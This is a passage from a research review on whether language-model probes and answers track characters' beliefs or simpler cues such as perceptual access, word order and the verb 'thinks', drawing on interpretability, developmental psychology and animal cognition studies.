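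The sentence before the belief question contains the answer, so a model's errors on that question can't come from a failure to infer what James believes. Either the model's own knowledge overrides the text, or the model treats the question as a request for the correct answer.

Mechanist also looked for the attention heads responsible in Pythia-1B. Switching off one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on James's belief from 86% to 34% and left accuracy on the facts at 71%. Switching off three heads in later layers reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21%, while accuracy on James's belief rose to 100%. General language modelling hardly got worse in either case, and switching off random heads had little effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate heads for attributed beliefs and for its own.

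The same results fit a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to represent James as having a belief. The head in layer 4 may help copy the place named in the prompt, and the later heads may help the model recall the real one. Without the later heads, the model would copy "Los Angeles" in response to either question, which is correct about James's belief but not about the real location. Replacing "James believes" with "an outdated leaflet states" would be a simple way to distinguish the two explanations.

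### Losing track of the story

A model may also get a question about beliefs wrong because it has already lost track of who moved what. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, tried to measure how often this happens. They had a language model translate each story into a formal language with seven actions, such as "move", "grab" and "tell". An ordinary program then carried out the actions one at a time, rejected any that were impossible and recorded the resulting states. The language model was then given this record and answered the question.

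GPT-4o improved from 61.4% to 88.3% on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for things in a house, where humans score 82.5%. On MuMa-ToM, which involves several people, it improved from 41.8% to 88.8%, against 93.5% for humans. On FanToM, which consists of conversations that people join and leave, it reached 80.0%, against 87.5% for humans. With the translated actions but not the checked states, it scored between 74.7% and 79.6% on the three benchmarks. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mainly because of unreliable parsing and state tracking.

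Two details weaken this conclusion about beliefs. First, the program's record of states includes which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. The model therefore receives the characters' perceptual access as well as the state of the world, which is most of what it needs to infer a belief. Second, many of the questions are about goals, and on MMToM-QA most of the improvement came from these. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7% on goal questions, but only from 85.3% to 91.0% on belief questions. On MuMa-ToM, however, its accuracy on belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%, so keeping track of states does seem to be an obstacle in stories with several people.

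Yi and colleagues also read 40 of the remaining errors on the first two benchmarks. In 13, the record was wrong or incomplete. In the other 27, the record was correct but the model still inferred the wrong belief or goal. For instance, it inferred that a woman who saw the chips in the microwave and left them there had been looking for chips.

A probe's low score on the protagonist label is therefore ambiguous. The model may not represent Noor's belief, or it may have misread the event that her belief depends on. A high oracle score on the same texts would rule out the misreading, but only if the probe tracked the events of the story rather than the number of times milk is mentioned.

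### Whose belief is the oracle label?

Zhu and colleagues describe the oracle label as the model's own belief, and Bortoletto and colleagues write of "beliefs of self". On this view, a model that represents the pitcher as holding almond milk believes the pitcher holds almond milk, as a reader might. The label could instead represent the state of the story and be nobody's belief. *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark that classifies the beliefs in a story by depth, takes this view. It puts such facts at "Order 0", below anyone's belief, and describes them as "not held by any actor".

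In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) give reasons for caution even about probes for plain facts. They trained probes on LLaMA-30B to separate true statements from false ones about animals, cities, companies and other topics. The probes did well on new topics, but five of the six did worse than chance on negated statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"). Adding some negated statements to the training set helped surprisingly little. The probes had evidently learned something that merely coincided with truth in the training data. The paper's candidates include "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" and "believed by person X".

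They do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies, and similarly, a system that only predicts words may do better if it keeps track of what is true. They consider it largely an empirical question whether a given model does this. But the argument from usefulness supports both readings of the oracle label. Knowing what is in Noor's pitcher helps a model predict the next sentence of the story, whether or not it believes anything about a pitcher that doesn't exist.

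Role-play can help separate what a model says in a given context from what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They applied truth probes, trained on ordinary factual statements, to claims that people of the period accepted but we now reject, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Training the model on 300 answers in character raised the probe scores of these claims by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. When the researchers made the model assert such a claim and then asked "Are you sure?", it stood by the claim 14% of the time.

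A more thorough method of character training moved the claims by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. The model was more likely to defend individual statements with higher probe scores, although the correlation was weak (0.21). So the probes detect something related to the model's behaviour beyond the role. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probes might still be measuring coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief.

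The oracle probes have passed no comparable test. Researchers trained and tested them on stories where nothing distinguishes "true" from "true in this story". A story that contradicts common knowledge would distinguish the two. Suppose the narrator mentions that France has moved its capital to Lyon. The oracle label for "The capital of France is Lyon" is then 1, while a model that still relies on what it learned in training would represent the statement as false. If a probe trained on stories like Noor's classified the statement as true and a probe trained on plain facts classified it as false, the oracle label would track story state. If the two probes agreed across many such stories, there would be more support for saying that the oracle probes read the model's own beliefs.

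Researchers who don't study stories also commonly use the word "belief" loosely. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) trains probes to read an agent's position, whether it has a key and whether a door is open, and calls the results the agent's beliefs. The word fits better here, because the agent has to act on this information. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects to a guessing-game experiment in which researchers took a read-out of a model's secret word as a belief the model had held all along. The read-out may show only which word the model favours when it is asked.

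"Story state" is the safer name for the oracle label because it describes what the researchers labelled and leaves open whether the model believes it.

### Truth probes that find a character's opinion

The character's views still had some effect on the role-playing models' truth scores. Relative to the same model without the role, false claims scored higher if the character would have accepted them than if the character would have rejected them. In other experiments this effect was so large that the measure of truth tracked a character's opinion instead of the truth.

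Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, examined contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model knows without any labels. Each question appears twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). The method trains a probe *p* to make the following loss small, summed over all questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

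The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes it for assigning 0.5 to everything. The hope was that few things in a model besides knowledge would meet both conditions.

Any yes-or-no property of the questions meets them. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term is then (h − h)², which is 0, and the second is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, 0, whether h stands for the correct answer or for the presence of the word "banana".

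Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla-70B with positive and negative film reviews. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random after each review, the probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, and many probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. They then replaced the random words with the opinion of Alice, whom the prompt introduced as an expert everyone copies. Each review was followed at random by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeated the test on Mistral-7B, where adding Alice's opinion reduced most probes to chance accuracy on the true label. Normalising the activations within each cluster, so that the most prominent difference between texts counts for less, recovered some of the lost accuracy.

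Logistic regression with correct labels still worked well in all of these experiments, so the truth was still present in Chinchilla's activations. The unsupervised methods picked out whatever was most prominent, and a sentence about Alice was more prominent than the tone of a review. Which variable dominates the activations therefore depends on the text. It was the facts in Noor's story and a character's opinion in these experiments.

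Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote that this result doesn't require the model to represent Alice's belief. Every text ends with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", shortly after the sentence about Alice. A probe that detected whether the two sentences contain the same word would make the same predictions as one that read Alice's opinion. Whether the two words match is their XNOR, and the protagonist label is the same kind of function of what Noor saw and what is true.

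Matching one word with another can't explain the results of a subtler version of the experiment. Alice classifies short texts by topic and always gives the wrong answer when the topic is a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt shows some of her earlier answers but not her answer to the final text. On texts about companies, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search predicted the wrong answer Alice would give, and on other topics they were mostly right. But a probe could produce these results without representing Alice, by combining "this is the correct topic" with "this text is about a company".

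## Probes that read who saw what

Perceptual access is the hardest of the rival variables to separate from belief. Balancing true and false beliefs controls for world state but not for access. In the standard story, access predicts Noor's belief perfectly because seeing the swap changes her mind.

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, write this dependence as two steps. For a person *a*, a sequence of events *e* and a set of rules *R* about who observes what,

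H = Access(a, e, R)

b = Update(b₀, H, R)

H is the evidence a person has obtained, *b₀* is what they believed at the start, and *b* is what they believe now. Noor starts out believing the milk is oat milk, and what she believes now depends only on whether H contains the swap. The second step therefore repeats the result of the first. On such stories, nobody could tell a probe that had learned *b* from one that had learned H.

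### A label that amounts to access

Some researchers train probes to predict only whether a story is a true-belief or a false-belief story. In Noor's case, this label is just *s*, whether she saw the swap. Unlike the protagonist label, it doesn't depend on the truth of any statement, so a linear probe that detected *s* would score 100% on it.

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, used this label to compare language models with the human brain. In their recordings from people's prefrontal cortex, 49 of 212 neurons (23%) fired at different rates in true-belief and false-belief trials. They gave language models nearly the same materials, 76 short stories in matched pairs. A question followed each story, worded the same for both stories in a pair ("Where will Charles look for his wallet?"). They averaged the activations over the words of the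 question and trained a logistic regression on each layer to predict whether the story was a true-belief or false-belief one. They kept both stories in a pair on the same side of the train/test split, so a probe could not benefit from having memorised one of them.

Probes identified the type of story with an average accuracy of 75% in models with at least 12 billion parameters, and 81% in the best, Falcon-40b. They averaged 67% in smaller models, although those models answered false-belief questions no better than guessing. So probes could partly read the type of story even in models that couldn't use it to answer.

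Jamali and colleagues ran two controls. They first gave the models the questions without the stories, and accuracy on the questions fell to 47%, so the wording of the questions did not reveal the answers. They then shuffled the words of each story. The probes' accuracy fell to 55%, which shows that they relied on more than the presence of words such as "unaware". But shuffling also destroys the information about who saw what, so a probe that read only access would lose accuracy in the same way. This control is therefore not evidence that the probes read belief rather than access.

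The example stories show how far the label is from what a character believes. In one pair, the wind blows an apple off a tree either while Ned is away or while he watches. The apple ends up on the ground both times, and Ned's belief differs. In another pair, Charles leaves his wallet on a shop counter, and either it falls to the floor or nobody touches it. Charles expects to find it on the counter in both versions. A probe that read the content of his belief would give the same output for both and get one of them wrong. What the two false-belief stories have in common is that the character missed something. (This is slightly broader than "did not see", since Charles sees nothing happen in either version.)

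The same reservation applies to the comparison of individual units. In one layer of Falcon-40b, 6.3% of the activations differed significantly between the two types of story, compared with almost none in the early layers. Shuffling reduced the share of such units in the large models, so the units do respond to the content of the stories. But it is unclear whether they respond to beliefs or to missed events. The same is true of the human neurons, which Jamali and colleagues selected using the same contrast.

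### Children who reason "did not see, so will be wrong"

Developmental psychologists have argued about this ambiguity for years because it affects the false-belief task. William Fabricius holds that many children pass the task without any concept of belief, by using two rules that he calls perceptual access reasoning. The first rule is that people know about a thing if they can see it and don't know about it if they can't. The second is that people who know act correctly and people who don't know act wrongly.

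These rules are enough to predict where Maxi will look in the story of Maxi and the chocolate. Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate, so he doesn't know where it is, so he will go to the wrong cupboard. There are only two cupboards, so the wrong one is where he left it. A child can therefore answer correctly without thinking about what Maxi believes. In *Authors' Response to Commentaries* (2022), Fabricius calls this a "logical confound" between access reasoning and belief reasoning. He argues that if nobody can find a method that removes it, the view that passing the task shows an understanding of belief is "unchallenged, but unsupported".

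Adding a third location can help distinguish belief reasoning from perceptual access reasoning. Someone who reasons only about access can then infer that the character will choose a wrong location, but not which of the two wrong locations. According to *Perceptual access reasoning*, many four- and five-year-olds who pass the usual task often choose the irrelevant third location.

Emotions offer another way to test whether someone understands a false belief or only ignorance. Little Red Riding Hood does not know that the wolf is in her grandmother's bed. Someone who understands that she mistakes the wolf for her grandmother will expect her to be calm. Fabricius points to evidence that young children who realise she doesn't know about the wolf still expect her to be afraid. He takes this as a sign that they grasp her ignorance but not her false belief, and predict her feelings from the real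 situation instead.

The most discussed evidence comes from true-belief tasks. According to *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025), children usually pass these tasks before age four, begin to fail them at about four, when they start to pass false-belief tasks, and recover only at about eight to ten. In a typical story, a cat watches a flower move from Box 1 to Box 2, leaves, and comes back. She saw the move, so she should look in Box 2. But she can't see the flower when she returns, so a child who applies the access rules afresh will conclude that she doesn't know where it is and will choose Box 1.

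Schidelko and Rakoczy think children answer the question wrongly because it is oddly trivial. Everyone present saw the flower move, so a child asked where the cat will look may suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven on four versions of the story, separately varying the features that should trigger access reasoning and how trivial the question was. Children who had passed a false-belief task answered only 20% of the true-belief questions correctly in the standard version, but did better than chance in the other three.

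In one of those versions, the cat sees the move, then leaves and returns, while a cow misses the move. Neither animal can see the flower when the question is asked, so a child using the access rules would predict that both will search in the wrong place, and a child who assumes that everyone knows the facts would predict that both will search in the right place. Most children correctly predicted that the cat would search in the right place and the cow in the wrong one.

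Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had produced this result. In his reanalysis, 7½-year-olds averaged 0.90 in this condition, while 4½-year-olds averaged 0.55, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, object that this average includes children who had failed the false-belief task, although the dispute is only about those who passed. Among children who had passed, every age group answered at least 75% correctly. This is the right comparison, but the samples are small. The 165 children were spread evenly over four conditions, so this one had about ten per year of age, and fewer after the exclusions.

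Rakoczy and Schidelko write that no simpler heuristic would solve the version with two animals. That version does rule out the two access rules, but the simple rule that animals look for things where they last saw them still solves it. The cat last saw the flower in Box 2 and the cow last saw it in Box 1. This rule is more specific than "did not see, so will be wrong" because it gives a place, but it still involves only seeing and searching.

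In their reply, Rakoczy and Schidelko allow for a compromise. Children may have the concept of belief by age four but still use the access rules on some tasks, and this shortcut hides what they can do. The same could be true of language models, so a probe trained on standard stories might find the shortcut even in a model that can work out beliefs when a story requires it.

### Apes and lines of sight

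In animal research, the dispute is about an earlier step, from visible cues to seeing. Experiments around 2000 found that a low-ranking chimpanzee prefers food that a dominant rival cannot see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that this doesn't show that the chimpanzee understands seeing. It may have learned to stay away from food when a rival has an open line of sight to it. Anyone who also credits the chimpanzee with the thought "he sees it" still needs the line of sight to explain how it arrived at that thought, so adding the thought yields no new predictions.

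Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman raised a similar objection in 2005 to a study of 15-month-old infants, who looked longer when a person searched for a toy where it really was instead of where she had last seen it. They argued that the infants might expect people to look for an object where they last saw it, without attributing any belief to those people.

The best-known reply is the goggles test, which psychologists proposed to remove the visible cue. An animal first learns from its own experience that one kind of goggles is opaque and another is see-through. It then meets someone wearing a pair. The wearer's posture and line of sight don't show whether they can see, so the animal can predict their behaviour only by applying its own experience to them. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues ran a version with great apes, using a screen instead of goggles. Some apes had learned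 at close range that the screen was opaque and others that it was see-through, though it looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which a person stood behind the screen while an object moved. Only the apes that had learned the screen was opaque looked in anticipation towards where the object had been.

This is good evidence that apes represent something about seeing that a rule about visible lines of sight doesn't capture. It doesn't show whether they represent belief, because the rule "he will go where he last saw it" predicts the same glance. A similar test for language models could introduce an invented material early in the story, describe it as opaque or transparent, and later put a sheet of it between Noor and the pitcher. This would separate access from the usual words for it, but access and belief would remain as closely linked as before.

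Povinelli and Vonk's argument is also too strong to use against probes without qualification. Any text that lets a reader infer a belief must contain cues that support the inference. If the presence of those cues were enough to reject an attribution of belief, no evidence could support one, in people or in models. It is more useful to test what a system predicts when the same cue should lead to different beliefs.

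### What happens when the access changes

Zhu and colleagues looked for the words their probe directions depend on. They gave Mistral a story and measured how far its activations lay along the direction for "true for the protagonist, false for the oracle". They then calculated the gradient of this measurement with respect to each word's input vector, which shows how much a small change in that vector would change the measurement. The gradients were largest for the protagonist's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and the sentence about whether she perceived that event.

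Zhu and colleagues conclude that these elements together allow a full inference of what the protagonist and the oracle believe. The result does show that the directions are more than detectors for "does not see", since such detectors would not depend on the oat milk or the swap. But the result would look much the same if the model kept separate records of what happened and of what Noor saw, because those records depend on the same words, and gradients don't show how the model combines them. The analysis was worth doing because a finding that the sentence about perception didn't matter would have counted against the belief interpretation, but the actual finding supports that interpretation only weakly.

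Changing the story gives more direct evidence. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses very short stories about colours. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. The model then completes the sentence "Carol thinks the cup is". The order of the painters varies independently of whom Carol saw, so a model that repeated the last colour would be right only half the time. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87% overall, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. Three models with about 7 billion parameters passed regardless of the order.

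When the researchers changed only which painter Carol saw, the answer switched to the other colour in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% in Mistral-7B. These models' answers therefore depend on perceptual access, as any competent reader's would, since Carol's belief should change when her evidence does. But a model could also get these items right by finding the name after "sees" and reporting that person's colour.

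The comparison with stated beliefs is more helpful. Here the text supplies the belief ("Anna believes the cup is blue") instead of leaving the model to derive it from what Anna saw. Adding a clause about visibility left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases in both Qwen models and 95% in Mistral, with 200 items per model. The models can therefore answer questions about belief without relying on what the character saw. A probe that had learned only who saw what would find no signal in a story that states the belief and describes no seeing, so stated beliefs are a simple test for any probe trained on stories like Noor's. However, the models may be copying the answer from the text, because the basic item mentions just one colour.

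Steele and colleagues addressed this with a further experiment on GPT-4o-mini, in which a stated belief conflicts with a later event (80 items).

| What the story contains | Expected answer | Share of expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated colour, then the person sees someone paint the object another colour | new colour | 91.2% |
| Stated colour, then someone paints it another colour unseen | stated colour | 83.8% |
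| Stated colour, then a visible repainting, then the statement again | stated colour | 100% |

Always giving the last colour would fail on the unseen repainting, and always trusting visible evidence over statements would fail when the story repeats the statement. One simple rule fits all three rows: give the last colour mentioned, unless the text marks the event as unseen. In stories this short, it is hard to say how following that rule differs from keeping track of a belief, and the experiment wasn't designed to find out. The experiment also covers only GPT-4o-mini's answers, since the model's activations are not public, and Steele and colleagues have not repeated it on a model whose activations they can read.

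In the open models, a small set of directions controlled answers about stated beliefs, and the same directions controlled answers about derived beliefs almost as well (with 74% to 97% of their effect, in models without instruction training). Both kinds of belief therefore seem to share a representation, even though the model looks back at what the character saw to derive the second kind. This representation is downstream of perceptual access, because it holds a colour and not a record of who was watching. But the same directions also controlled answers about the real colour of the cup, so a probe there could read the content of a belief without being able to tell that it was a belief.

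### Measuring access and belief separately

If identifying what a character perceived and working out what the character believes are different steps, a model might do one correctly and fail at the other. Chani Jung, Dongkwan Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 by adding a record of who perceived each event to two existing benchmarks, ToMi and FanToM. Models were generally good at identifying who had perceived what, but much worse at working out the resulting beliefs. The researchers then had models list each character's perceptions, remove from the story whatever the character had missed, and answer from what was left.

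Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, used the same record but kept every event in the story, putting "Liam does not know that" (or the equivalent for another character) before each event the character had missed. This substantially raised accuracy on false-belief questions in every model they tested, without lowering it on true-belief questions. Their prompting method, PICTURE, has the model itself write out what the character knows and doesn't know. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on BigToM's false-belief questions from 41.1% to 86.0%, and GPT-4o's on FanToM's from 52.5% to 91.5%. On average, it did 7.3% better on false beliefs than earlier prompting methods.

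Part of the gain comes from judging more accurately which events the character knows about. In 50 ToMi questions, GPT-3.5 treated an event the character had missed as known in 18% of cases when it had to delete such events, and in 2% with PICTURE. It treated events the character did know about as unknown in 30% of cases with deletion and 6% with PICTURE. Many of these older models' errors evidently came from the first of Yin's two steps. But we can't tell from a two-location story whether they took the second, because once the model has written that Liam doesn't know the radish was moved to the bottle, the crate is the only other possible answer.

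Yin and colleagues' own study goes further by using stories with more than two possible answers. In simulated households, people walk between rooms, see objects, move them and send each other messages. The researchers give a model the whole history and ask where each person believes each object is, with "doesn't know" as a possible answer. In a separate request, they ask the model to list the locations each person has learned about. In a third, they supply that list and ask for the beliefs again.

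Of the 2,852 beliefs, 247 are out of date because the object moved after the person saw or heard where it was. These are the false beliefs in the usual sense. The last two columns are worked out from the published counts.

| Model | Access | All beliefs | All beliefs, access supplied | Outdated beliefs | Outdated beliefs, access supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.8% | 49.3% | 60.2% | 8.9% | 22.7% |
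| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2% | 60.3% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.3% | 62.8% | 91.4% | 40.5% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.8% | 71.2% | 92.3% | 64.0% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 94.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86.5% | 94.7% | 99.6% | 88.3% | 97.2% |

Access was the main obstacle for Qwen3.5-27B, and giving it a list of what each person had learned doubled its score on outdated beliefs. The two smaller Qwen models still got about three quarters of the outdated beliefs wrong even with the list. They could not reliably infer what someone now believed from a record of what that person had learned. This is the clearest sign in this literature that tracking access and inferring belief are separate abilities in language models, at least in their answers.

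The access column counts every location a person ever learned about, including ones the person later corrected, so a model can score lower on access than on belief without contradiction. The supplied list leaves out searches that found nothing and the order of events, so a model still has to recover both from the story. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be errors about access.

The errors also don't all come from the same step. Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged 35.7% of the beliefs that should have stayed the same because there was no new evidence, but only 7.6% of those that should have changed. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the reverse, with 4.4% and 15.9%. A test that checks only whether a character saw the last event, as the story of Noor does, would miss this difference, because it concerns what happens to a belief after the evidence arrives or fails to arrive.

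### What a probe must predict beyond access

A model has to establish what Noor saw before it can work out what she believes, so finding access in the activations is progress towards an explanation. Access is a confound only when a probe reads access and not belief. The data from the standard experiment can't show whether a probe does this.

Let *Y* be the protagonist label and *Z* the output of any probe. As before, *s* is whether Noor saw the swap and *t* is whether the statement is true. Then

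I(Y; Z | s, t) ≤ H(Y | s, t) = 0

The left-hand side, the conditional mutual information, is how much the probe's output reduces our uncertainty about the label once we know *s* and *t*. It can't exceed the uncertainty that remains about the label (here H is entropy, not Yin's evidence). In Noor's story no uncertainty remains, because she accepts a statement exactly when *s* and *t* are equal. Even a perfect reading of her belief would therefore score no better than a reading of access combined with truth. The stories have to change so that *s* and *t* no longer determine the label, because more data or a better probe won't help.

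Adding a third kind of milk is the smallest change that does this. Suppose the statement is "The milk pitcher contains soy milk". Noor missed the swap and the statement is false, so *s* and *t* are both 0. A probe that combines access with truth will label the statement true for Noor, just as it does for oat milk, but she has no reason to believe the pitcher contains soy milk. If oat and soy statements are equally common among these texts, *s* and *t* leave one full bit of uncertainty about whether she believes the statement, and only a probe with information about the content of her belief can reduce it. Zhu and colleagues' statements name only the two kinds of milk in the story, so their data do not include this case.

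A belief probe's reading should also stay the same when perceptual access ends. If Noor watches the swap, takes a break and comes back to a closed pitcher, she still believes it holds almond milk. An access reasoner gets this wrong, as it does in the cat example. The reading should also change when a belief changes without any seeing, for example when Noor misses the swap and the coworker later confesses to it.

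The confession matters because a probe could pass the other two tests by tracking what Noor last saw in the pitcher. When sight is her only source of information, this is almost the same as tracking her belief, so the distinction matters little. It becomes important when somebody tells her something, especially something false.

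## Words of absence, order and recency of mention

A language model learns what Noor saw only from the words of the story, which are "sees" and "does not see" in her case and a stock phrase such as "while David is gone" in others. Order of mention can also reveal which place is out of date, because a narrator who tells events in the order they happen names the old place first and the new place last. In a standard false-belief story, these two cues together are enough to work out what the character believes, and a probe could use them without representing either what happened or who saw it.

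### Naming the first place or the last

Ed comes home, puts his keys in the hall and leaves his bag in the study. Seana then moves the keys from the hall to the study, and Ed either watches her or doesn't see it. Where does he think the keys are?

A respondent who always names the first place in the story answers "the hall", which is right only if Ed missed the move. One who always names the last place answers "the study", which is right only if he watched. Either rule scores 50% on a balanced set. But a respondent can get every item right by naming the first place when the story contains "doesn't see" and the last place otherwise.

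Ed's story belongs to a set of 192 passages that Sean Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023 with this problem in mind. They told each story in four orders:

| Opening | The move | First place named | Last place named |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys in the hall, bag in the study | from the hall to the study | hall | study |
| keys in the hall, bag in the study | to the study from the hall | hall | hall |
| bag in the study, keys in the hall | from the hall to the study | study | study |
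| bag in the study, keys in the hall | to the study from the hall | study | hall |

Ed's belief is the same in all four rows. The first place named is right in two of them if he missed the move, and the last place named is right in two if he watched, so the combined rule's accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Every passage also names each place twice, so counting mentions doesn't help, though it would in Noor's story.

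The passages don't balance the words of absence to the same degree. In the published examples, a character who knows about the move "watches" it, and one who doesn't is "gone" or "doesn't see" it. A respondent can still succeed by combining one of these phrases with a record of where the keys started and ended up. That takes some understanding of the move, but it only combines access with truth, and we can't distinguish that combination from belief using any story with two places.

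### Order gaps and copying

Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the coloured-cup stories of Steele and colleagues depended on which painter acted last. They define the order gap as accuracy when the painter Carol saw acted last, minus accuracy when that painter acted first.

The gap was 0.28. To see what this could mean, suppose a model repeats the last colour on a share *p* of the items and answers the rest correctly. Then

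accuracy = 1 − p/2 and order gap = p

With *p* at 0.28, accuracy should be 0.86, close to the 0.87 that Qwen2.5-3B scored. Steele and colleagues don't fit such a model, and other mixtures of errors could produce the same numbers. The score could reflect competence with a few slips, or it could mean that Qwen2.5-3B ignored Carol on more than a quarter of the items.

The other two small models failed in different ways. Pythia-2.8b's accuracy halved when the painter Carol saw went first, while Falcon3-3B was unreliable without favouring the last colour. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3B model reached an accuracy of 0.87, and order had no effect. The same accuracy can therefore come from quite different behaviour.

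Copying is a separate shortcut that works whenever the text contains only one possible answer. Steele and colleagues measured how much it can inflate scores on questions about what one person thinks another believes. For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is really red, and the model has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is". A 3B model scored 0.94 when the text mentioned only one colour. With both colours in the text it scored 0.28, well below the 0.50 expected from choosing between them at random, because it tended to give the cup's real colour. A researcher who used only the one-colour version would have concluded that the model could track second-order beliefs.

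A larger model can also pass one version and fail another. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.88 on the two-colour version but only 0.57 to 0.65 when the question was about a moved object. Its order gap on the moved-object question was 0.6 to 0.7. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.97 on that question, with an order gap of 0.07.

All of these figures concern answers, but the same check works for probes and costs little. A researcher can train a probe on stories in mixed order and report its accuracy for each order separately. BigToM doesn't allow this for Noor's story, which always names almond milk last. (The position of the answer is also a possible confound when Sahin and colleagues compare beliefs with photographs.)

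### What the verb "thinks" does

The 192 passages, which Rivière and colleagues also used, end either with "thinks" or with an action such as "goes to get". Ed's belief is the same either way, so the verb shouldn't change which place the model names.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran the passages through 41 open-weight models from five families. For each passage they computed the log odds of the two places:

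log odds = log p(original place) − log p(new place)

Trott and colleagues then tested whether the log odds depended on what the character had seen, with the first and last place named as separate predictors. This effect was significant in 14 of the 41 models after correction for multiple testing, and it was in the right direction in all 14. Order of mention can't explain this result because it varies independently of what the character saw. They do not report how strongly order affected the answers.

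Still, the models were not very good at the task. The best chose the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Rewording the ending as a question raised the average for instruction-tuned models by less than three points. None of the 41 is a frontier model, and newer models pass standard false-belief stories, so the figures are best read as a measure of how smaller open models perform. Those are also the models researchers usually probe.

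Trott and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much of human performance the statistics of language can explain, and they used models trained on text to estimate those statistics. They predicted people's answers from each model's log odds, and adding what the character had seen improved the prediction for every model. What the character had seen also affected people more than it affected any model. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original place after "thinks" than after "looks for", but the size of this effect in people was typical of the models, at the 49th percentile of their effects.

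So word patterns are enough to explain the verb's effect on people, but in these models they are not enough to explain the effect of what the character saw. Text plausibly teaches the verb's effect because we tend to write "Alex knows" when Alex is right and "Alex thinks" when Alex is wrong or we aren't sure, which makes "thinks" weak evidence of a false belief. The conclusion about what the character saw is less secure, since a better model trained on the same kind of text might explain that effect too.

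Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 models and found that the verb improves accuracy when the character's belief is false and reduces it when the belief is true. Their accuracy figures for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining are easier to interpret when converted to the share of passages in which the model chose the original place. A perfect model would choose it in every passage where the character missed the move and in none where the character saw it.

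| OLMo 2 | "thinks", missed the move | "thinks", saw the move | "goes to get", missed the move | "goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 29% | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

For the 13B model, the verb matters more than what the character saw. When the character watched the move, replacing "goes to get" with "thinks" raises the share of answers naming the original location from 10% to 81%. With "thinks", the share is only 13 points higher when the character missed the move. The model would score 94% on a test of only false-belief stories ending in "thinks", although it gives nearly the same answers when the belief is true.

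Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked that these passages were not in OLMo 2's training data, and the balanced order of mention rules out recency as an explanation. They suggest that the model has learned a stereotyped response to mental-state words, but say it may also do some real reasoning about beliefs. The table supports both points. In the two larger models, what the character saw has an effect with either verb, and the effect is larger with "goes to get" (44 points in the 13B model and 58 in the 32B model). Across the 17 models, instruction tuning partly reduced the verb's influence, and further training for step-by-step reasoning increased it.

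They also looked for the verb's effect in the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They subtracted the activations at the end of the "goes to get" version from those at the end of the "thinks" version and averaged the difference over eleven of the twelve scenarios. They then added the resulting vector to the activations for the "goes to get" version of the remaining scenario. This made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, much as the word "thinks" does.

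A direction that improves a model's answers about false beliefs can easily be mistaken for a representation of those beliefs. Researchers built this direction from a change of wording, with no reference to what anyone saw. The model's accuracy on true beliefs shows that the direction doesn't represent belief, so anyone who steers a model along a supposed belief direction should report that accuracy too.

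### Changing the prompt around the belief

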